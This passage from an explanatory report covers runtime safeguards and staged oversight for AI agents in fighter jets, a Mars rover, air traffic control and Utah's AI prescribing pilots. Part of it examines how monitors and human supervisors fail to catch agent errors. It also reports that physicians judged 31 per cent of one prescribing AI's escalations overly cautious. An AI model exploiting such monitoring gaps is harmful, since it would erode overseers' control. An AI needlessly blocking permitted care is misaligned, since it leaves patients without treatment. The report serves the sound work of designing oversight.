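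These flights showed that agents trained in simulation could control a real fighter in violent manoeuvres. They are much weaker evidence of reliability, because the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights and so did not build up a test record for any one version. The flights also relied on a trained pilot watching for trouble, a safeguard that is expensive and unavailable on an aircraft without a crew.

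In September 2024 the same aircraft tested an automatic safeguard. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system called Guardrails that blends two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is e^(−βh), where h measures how far the aircraft is from losing its last safe way out and β is a constant. With β = 1, the backup has 5 per cent of the control at h = 3, half at h = 0.7, and all of it at h = 0. To calculate h, the system simulates its backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, and checks whether the aircraft would stay within its limits throughout.

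A human pilot, not an AI agent, flew all 14 tests and deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and did not cross a virtual fence. This is a good way to test a safeguard that is supposed to work whoever is in control, although an agent could change its commands faster than any person. Fourteen successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent.

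The flights exposed several imperfections. The force on the pilot briefly exceeded the 4g limit by a fraction of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than in the system's simple model. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The guardrails also began to act fairly far from the altitude floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on its pitch and angle of attack. The loss of speed is more worrying than the small overshoots, because it can be dangerous and none of the limits under test covered it.

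### Simulating a plan before carrying it out

When there is time, operators can simulate an agent's whole plan before any of it takes effect. This requires much less of the simulator than certifying a policy does, because the simulator only has to be right about one plan under that day's conditions rather than every situation the agent might face.

NASA's Perseverance rover made the first AI-planned drives on another planet on 8 and 10 December 2025, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover. JPL's engineers used Anthropic's Claude models, which are general-purpose and did not learn to drive by trial and error in a rover simulator. Claude studied images and slope data collected from orbit, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and produced a series of waypoints. The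 engineers ran the resulting commands through a digital twin of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

The number of variables is a poor measure of how good the check was, because a simulator can compute half a million values from a bad map. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the engineers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. Ground-level images that Claude had not seen showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers divided that part of the route more finely. According to JPL, however, the AI created the route without input from human planners. If Anthropic's version is right, people corrected the plan using information that Claude lacked, and the drives are evidence for the whole process, not for Claude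 alone.

On Mars, the rover's AutoNav system added a further layer of protection by using the rover's cameras to steer around obstacles between waypoints. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows it choosing among possible paths during the second drive. AutoNav can avoid some hazards that a simulation on Earth can miss, but soft sand is harder to detect. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into soft sand and never got out.

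A rover can wait for hours while engineers check its plan. An air traffic agent has perhaps a minute, which is enough to test a plan in a fast simulator, as the rule-based agent Mallard already does. A fighter pilot's commands change many times a second, so Guardrails simulates only the escape manoeuvre.

### Where the safeguard fails

A safeguard needs somewhere safe to go, a limit to enforce, and reliable information about both. The table compares four settings.

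| Setting | Possible fallback | Limits that engineers can write down | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small satellite | Drift, or face the Sun | Rotation speed, angle from the Sun | Wrong estimates of direction |
| Aircraft in cruise | Fly level, or turn away | Height, speed, load, distance from a fence | It cannot stop, and needs a lot of room |
| Air traffic sector | Leave aircraft on their present clearances | Minimum separation | The fallback lasts only minutes |
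| Patient with septic shock | No dose that is safe for every patient | Maximum dose, lowest blood pressure | The numbers can look safe while the patient gets worse |

A satellite like InnoCube is the easiest case because it can tumble without harm. An aircraft in cruise has to keep moving, so its fallback needs space. The radius of a level turn is V²/(g tan φ), where V is speed, φ is the bank angle and g is the acceleration due to gravity. An airliner flying at 230 metres per second with a bank of 25 degrees has a turning radius of about 11.6 kilometres. A safeguard that used this turn to avoid forbidden airspace straight ahead would have to start turning the aircraft at least that far from the boundary.

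In air traffic control, a controller who *ensures* separation already keeps the traffic in something close to a safe set, and the fallback is to give no further instructions. But aircraft soon reach the next sector, and new ones arrive. At 450 knots, an aircraft crosses 60 nautical miles in eight minutes, so a controller or another system would have to take over within that time. If the agent had been handling more traffic than a person can, the controller would not be an adequate backup. The agent's workload should therefore stay within what the backup can manage, even though this gives up some of the agent's benefit.

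Wrong sensor data can make a safeguard fail even if its logic is perfect. If the vehicle's sensor overstates its distance from the wall by 5 metres, the filter will make it brake too late, and it will hit the wall at up to 4.5 metres per second. An input manager can reject impossible readings, but this one is plausible. Designers who know the largest likely error can subtract it from every reading, so that the vehicle starts to brake 5 metres sooner. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) addresses the same problem for drones that lose accurate satellite navigation. It considers filtering the policy's observations as well as its actions. For instance, a filter could report another drone as closer than it seems and leave the policy to keep the drones apart. This preserves more of the policy's skill, but works only if the policy responds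 sensibly.

Needless interventions can also do harm. If a safeguard raises a false alarm every 100 hours, and its emergency manoeuvre causes an accident once in 100,000 uses, false alarms alone will cause an accident every 10 million hours, doubling the accident rate in the earlier example. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system does not act during landing or refuelling, or when a part it depends on has failed. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to delay the automatic recovery until less than 1.5 seconds remained. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

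Intervening at the last moment works for an F-16 because the danger is obvious and the escape takes seconds. Neither is true of septic shock. A monitor could cap the dose of vasopressor and sound an alarm when mean arterial pressure fell below 65 millimetres of mercury, a common treatment target. This would catch gross errors, but a patient can meet the target while the organs receive too little blood. A barrier condition would need trusted equations, which do not exist for sepsis. The remaining fallback is a doctor, who may need several minutes to examine the patient and decide what to do, so the monitor would have to call for help well before there was clear evidence of a problem.

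## Widening authority in stages, and withdrawing it

A monitor that alerts a person works only if that person is ready to take over. People are most ready when they check every decision, so operators usually start a new agent under close supervision and relax it as evidence builds. Each relaxation removes a protection, but also lets operators see behavior that the protection had hidden.

### Five degrees of authority

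| Stage | New evidence | What it cannot show | Reason to move on | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs unseen beside human decisions | How the agent handles real inputs, and where it differs from people | Where its own decisions would have led | Experts have examined the differences and found none dangerous | Dangerous choices, or failures on live data |
| Advises | Whether people understand and use the advice | How the agent would perform alone | People reliably reject bad advice | People start to accept bad advice |
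| Acts after approval | Whether an approved decision takes effect correctly | What would have followed without the approver | Corrections are few and minor | A correction that averted serious harm |
| Acts, with later review | The results of uncorrected decisions | Very rare failures and slow harms | A clean record long enough for the risk | Serious harm, or more disagreements |
| Acts alone | Results in long, ordinary use | Failures that nobody notices | No further stage | A change in the setting or in performance |

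The value of the first stage depends on the job. If an agent decides whether to renew a prescription, reviewers can compare its answer with a doctor's, and the test leaves out little except the patient's response. The test leaves out much more for an air traffic agent because, as in EASA's shadow operations, its instructions never reach the aircraft.

Later review protects the people affected only if it happens before the harm develops. A doctor who learns after a week that a skin cream is unsuitable can still stop the treatment in time. In air traffic control, reviewing a bad clearance a week later can only help to prevent the next one, so the fourth stage would give the aircraft involved no more protection than the fifth.

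### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a pilot in Utah in which AI issues first-time prescriptions for acne. The patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the system produces a treatment plan within about 15 minutes. A physician's role shrinks in three stages, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Regulators could use the same staged release for a policy that flies an aircraft, although it works quite differently from the prescribing system.

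ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out the stages as the company described them:

| Stage | Patients | Physician's role | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
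| 3 | All later patients | A physician reviews 10 per cent each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None stated |

To advance, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* (2026) reports that Nolla tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch, and that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, bringing the total to about 600.

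If 500 patients had no serious events, the zero-failure bound would put the rate of such events below about 0.6 per cent. But if the 500 include the first 100, whose prescriptions were checked by physicians, the physicians could have stopped the worst ones. Only the other 400 patients would then have received unchecked prescriptions, so the limit for the AI alone would be 0.75 per cent.

Either figure would be alarming if it were the true rate, since 0.6 per cent of 100,000 patients is 600 people. The true rate is probably far lower, because creams and gels for acne seldom do serious harm even when a doctor chooses badly. But the rarity of serious harm also makes the requirement of no serious events very easy to meet. If doctors' acne prescriptions caused one serious event per 100,000 patients and the AI's caused ten, the AI would still have a 95 per cent chance of causing none in 500 patients.

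The agreement target can detect errors that are much more common, though not precisely. If physicians would disagree with 8 per cent of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, it still has about an 18 per cent chance of drawing five or fewer disagreements in its first 100 cases.

This pilot's safety comes mostly from its narrow scope, not from the numbers. The patients are adults with mild to moderate acne, and clinicians handle any medicine that is not applied to the skin. The thresholds fit that risk reasonably well, but they would not fit isotretinoin, an acne drug taken by mouth that can cause severe birth defects. A clean safety record with creams would not justify adding it to the pilot.

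### The earlier renewal pilot

Utah had already let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. Both sides signed the contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), in October 2025. It has a similar sequence with larger numbers. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000, a physician checks it afterwards. Physicians then review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

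A thousand unchecked patients without a serious event would put the rate of such events below 0.3 per cent. But the pilot covers about 190 drugs, so 1,000 patients would provide only about five per drug if they were spread evenly. Five patients without a serious event are compatible with a rate as high as 45 per cent. The list includes flecainide, which can cause dangerous heart rhythms in some patients, and apixaban, a blood thinner that can be dangerous to take and to stop suddenly. A good overall record, mostly from drugs for blood pressure and allergies, would be very weak evidence that the system handles either drug safely. Utah could instead have required a separate record for each group of drugs with similar dangers.

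The contract also lists the quantities to measure, such as agreement between AI and physician, but sets no pass mark for any of them. Nolla's published targets improve on this.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answered that a physician was still reviewing every decision, and that officials could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This answer was fair for the first phase but did not settle whether the later phases would be safe. The American College of Physicians (2026)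 also wrote to the board in June, urging strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cases in which the AI recommended renewal | 72% |
| Recommended renewals that the first physician approved | 91% |
| Recommended renewals that the first or second physician approved | 97% |
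| Clinical escalations that physicians considered appropriate | 69% |
| Clinical escalations that they considered overly cautious | 31% |

Doctronic would miss Nolla's 95 per cent target if only the first physician's verdict counted, but would meet it on the combined verdict. The combined figure is biased in the AI's favour because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had asked for more information, so the second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. A fairer method would also send a random sample of the approved renewals to a second physician.

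High agreement can also hide errors, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, it and the physician could both agree on the wrong answer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether to require access to patients' health records, which the state considered in May. Checking even a sample of cases against those records would make the agreement rate much more informative.

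About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements as posing at most "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The results are encouraging for routine cases, but they come from a small sample reviewed by the company's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review.

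Stanford HAI had expected the pilot to become an autonomous system at scale "swiftly". Seven months in, it was still in its first phase, so it had at least not advanced automatically. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10 per cent of cases in the second phase, but the contract requires review of all 1,000 patients. If the reviews found no errors, 100 of them would support an upper limit of 3 per cent on the error rate, compared with 0.3 per cent for 1,000. The state should therefore settle how many cases will be reviewed before it lets the pilot advance.

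### A trial in live airspace, on paper

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a hypothetical trial in which an agent recommends clearances to a controller. Its value lies in the decisions that NATS and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) would have to make before running it.

In the scenario, a dedicated safety officer watches, the system records every recommendation and the controller's response, and CAA observers can inspect the results. A trial oversight board sets the entry and exit criteria and decides whether to continue, change or halt the trial. The case study leaves the thresholds open. One workable set of rules would be:

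| Decision | Who or what makes it | Possible grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Start the trial | Oversight board, with the CAA's agreement | This exact version has passed its examination, coped with faulty data in simulation and run unseen on the sector's live feeds |
| Withhold advice | A simple automatic check | Old radar data, a flight plan that conflicts with the aircraft's track, or traffic outside the tested range |
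| Switch the agent off | The controller | Any reason, without having to justify it |
| End the session | Safety officer | Advice that would have left aircraft without assured separation, or a distracted controller |
| Suspend the trial | Oversight board or CAA | The same fault twice, an unexplained fault or any change to the policy |

The automatic check is necessary because a policy can produce a confident recommendation from bad data, with no sign to the controller that anything is wrong. At 450 knots, an aircraft travels 0.75 nautical miles in the six seconds between radar updates. If its position froze on the screen for 40 seconds, the aircraft would be 5 miles from where the agent placed it, which equals the minimum separation. A rule that withheld advice after two missed updates would limit that error to about 2 miles. The check should be ordinary code outside the agent, like the input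 managers that protect aircraft.

A trial could also monitor the policy's entropy, −Σ p ln p, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability p over the possible actions. With five actions, entropy is 1.61 if all are equally likely, and 0.22 if one has a probability of 96 per cent and the others 1 per cent each. High entropy is a good reason to withhold advice, but low entropy does little to justify trusting it, because a network can give the wrong action a high probability in a situation it never trained on.

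A fall in overrides does not show that the agent has improved, because its policy is frozen. If controllers reject 10 per cent of its advice in the first month and 3 per cent in the sixth, the traffic may have become easier, or the controllers may have learned which advice is sound or stopped checking it.

### Whether a supervisor makes early authority safe

Both the Utah pilots and the air traffic scenario assume that a person will catch the agent's mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned this assumption in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She observed that designers automate a job because people are unreliable, then ask a person to check that the machine is working. People cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. They also lose the practice that kept them skilled, yet the machine hands over control only when the situation is unusually hard. Bainbridge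 concluded that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training its operators.

Rarity also makes errors harder to spot. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for a target. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Supervisors may therefore miss a larger share of an agent's errors when it errs less often.

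Suppose an agent gives dangerous advice once in every 1,000 recommendations, and a controller catches 90 per cent of these errors. One recommendation in 10,000 then does harm. If a long run of good advice reduces the controller's catch rate to 50 per cent, harm becomes five times as common even though the agent has not changed.

Recent experiments show that people trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues gave six clinical cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course in using AI. Half received correct advice from a language model, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. All were free to ignore the advice. The first group scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic accuracy and the second 73.3 per cent. The doctors worked from written cases under a time limit, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a clinic.

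Loss of skill is harder to prove. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths during colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The 2025 study was observational, and the centres became busier over the same period, so the AI may not account for the whole fall. In a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in 2026, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent in a later test of understanding, and those without one averaged 67 per cent. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did much better than those who let it write the code, which suggests that how people use AI matters as much as whether they use it.

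Other evidence suggests that human review can remain meaningful when AI is involved. A Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women used AI to sort mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest risk. In the final results, published in 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings, compared with 1.76 under standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists had 44 per cent fewer readings to do. The AI directed their attention to the cases that most needed it, but they still made the decisions. Doctronic's reviewers also did more than rubber-stamp its recommendations, at least in the early months, when they asked for more information on 9 per cent of the renewals it recommended.

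Supervision is therefore a safeguard, but its strength varies, so operators should measure it. Airport security does this by projecting fake weapons onto X-ray images of luggage and recording whether the screener reports them. NATS could plant bad recommendations in simulator sessions, though not in live traffic, and require controllers to catch a set share of them before expanding the agent's authority. Controllers could also work some shifts without the agent to preserve their skills. This would reduce the agent's benefit, but the trial depends on a controller who can run the sector alone.

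### Watching for change after the grant

A frozen policy can become unsafe because its surroundings change. NATS may redraw a route, airlines may buy aircraft that climb differently, or patients may start taking a new drug that interacts with an old one. Engineers call this drift. They can look for it by checking the agent's results and by comparing its inputs, such as current traffic or patients, with those in the original evidence.

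A running score can detect a change in results sooner than a monthly average. Suppose reviewers normally disagree with 2 per cent of an agent's decisions and want an alarm if this rises to 6 per cent. Each disagreement adds ln(0.06/0.02), or 1.10, to the score. Each agreement subtracts ln(0.98/0.94), or 0.042, but the score never goes below zero. If the alarm sounds when the score reaches 4, there would be one false alarm in several thousand reviews. After a rise to 6 per cent, the alarm would sound after about 130 reviews on average. If physicians review a tenth of the agent's prescriptions, it will have issued about 1,300 between the rise and the alarm.

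Sampling can easily miss dangerous decisions when they are rare. If an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are dangerous, a 10 per cent sample has a 41 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Under Nolla's rule, a physician also reviews every side effect, which helps if the patient notices and reports it.

Operators should therefore collect near misses as well as accidents, such as cases where a controller rejected advice as unsafe, a safeguard was triggered, or a pharmacist questioned a renewal. Utah's contract requires Doctronic to report adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware" and to send monthly reports, but sets no separate deadline for reporting serious harm. Monthly reporting is too slow when the same fault could affect the next patient within minutes.

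Suspending authority should require less evidence than granting it. A single unexplained dangerous decision is weak evidence about the failure rate but a good reason to return the agent to the previous stage while engineers investigate. In Utah, the state or the company can end the Doctronic agreement at any time and for any reason, and the agreement lapses after 12 months unless the state extends it. Patients would then renew prescriptions the ordinary way. The automatic expiry is useful because it means someone has to make the case for continuing.

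### When a new version must requalify

Developers will also want to change the agent. After physicians judged 31 per cent of clinical escalations overly cautious, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients, but the new version would approve cases that the tested one sent to a doctor, and those cases have the least evidence behind them. The contract allows for regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety settings, but does not require an updated system to repeat an earlier phase.

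Repeating every stage after every change would be wasteful and might discourage developers from fixing faults. For a system that makes separate decisions, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same past cases. If the answers differ in 40 cases out of 10,000, physicians can examine all 40. For an air traffic agent, one changed instruction alters everything that follows, so engineers need to rerun whole simulated episodes. The new version should then run unseen or only advise for a time before it receives its predecessor's authority.

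A medical device manufacturer normally needs new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The agency finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

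The plan for a neural network that doses insulin might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on new patients' records while keeping the same inputs and maximum dose. The protocol would reserve test data that developers never use for training, and might rule out any version that gives more insulin than the approved one when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. If a version met every condition, the manufacturer could release it without a new application. The plan would not cover a version that failed any condition, or an extension of the device to younger children.

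These plans suit small, foreseeable changes whose effects a manufacturer can test much better than they suit a redesigned reward, because the new policy could behave differently in situations the protocol does not cover. The guidance also allows for changes that the software makes automatically, so in principle a network could adapt to each wearer. The manufacturer would then need tests that run without an engineer and reliably reject a bad version.

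State and federal law do not ordinarily allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own rules for its pilot programs and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Any control over updates to the AI in those programs has to come from the state's contracts.

### Who answers for the agent's decisions

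In the air traffic scenario, the controller remains responsible for every clearance, including those the agent suggested. This is reasonable while the controller has time to judge the advice and can reject it without penalty. It becomes unfair if NATS relies on the agent to give each controller more aircraft than a person can follow. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled.

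Utah has moved responsibility towards the company. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its system and forbids it to disclaim liability in its terms of service for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Injured patients can still sue. According to Saag's *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat*, Doctronic's malpractice insurance holds the AI to the same standard as a physician.

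Under Doctronic's contract, the state will not discipline doctors for relying on the AI if their only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. This avoids punishing someone who made no decision, but it removes the deterrent of losing a licence.

EASA lists responsibility under advanced automation among the questions that aviation authorities should put to applicants, but does not answer it. A sensible approach would make each party responsible for what it controls. The developer can be responsible for the version it released, and the operator for the conditions in which it used the agent and how many people it left on duty. Whoever signs the approval for the next stage should be responsible for making sure there was enough evidence, so the approval needs a named person and a written reason.
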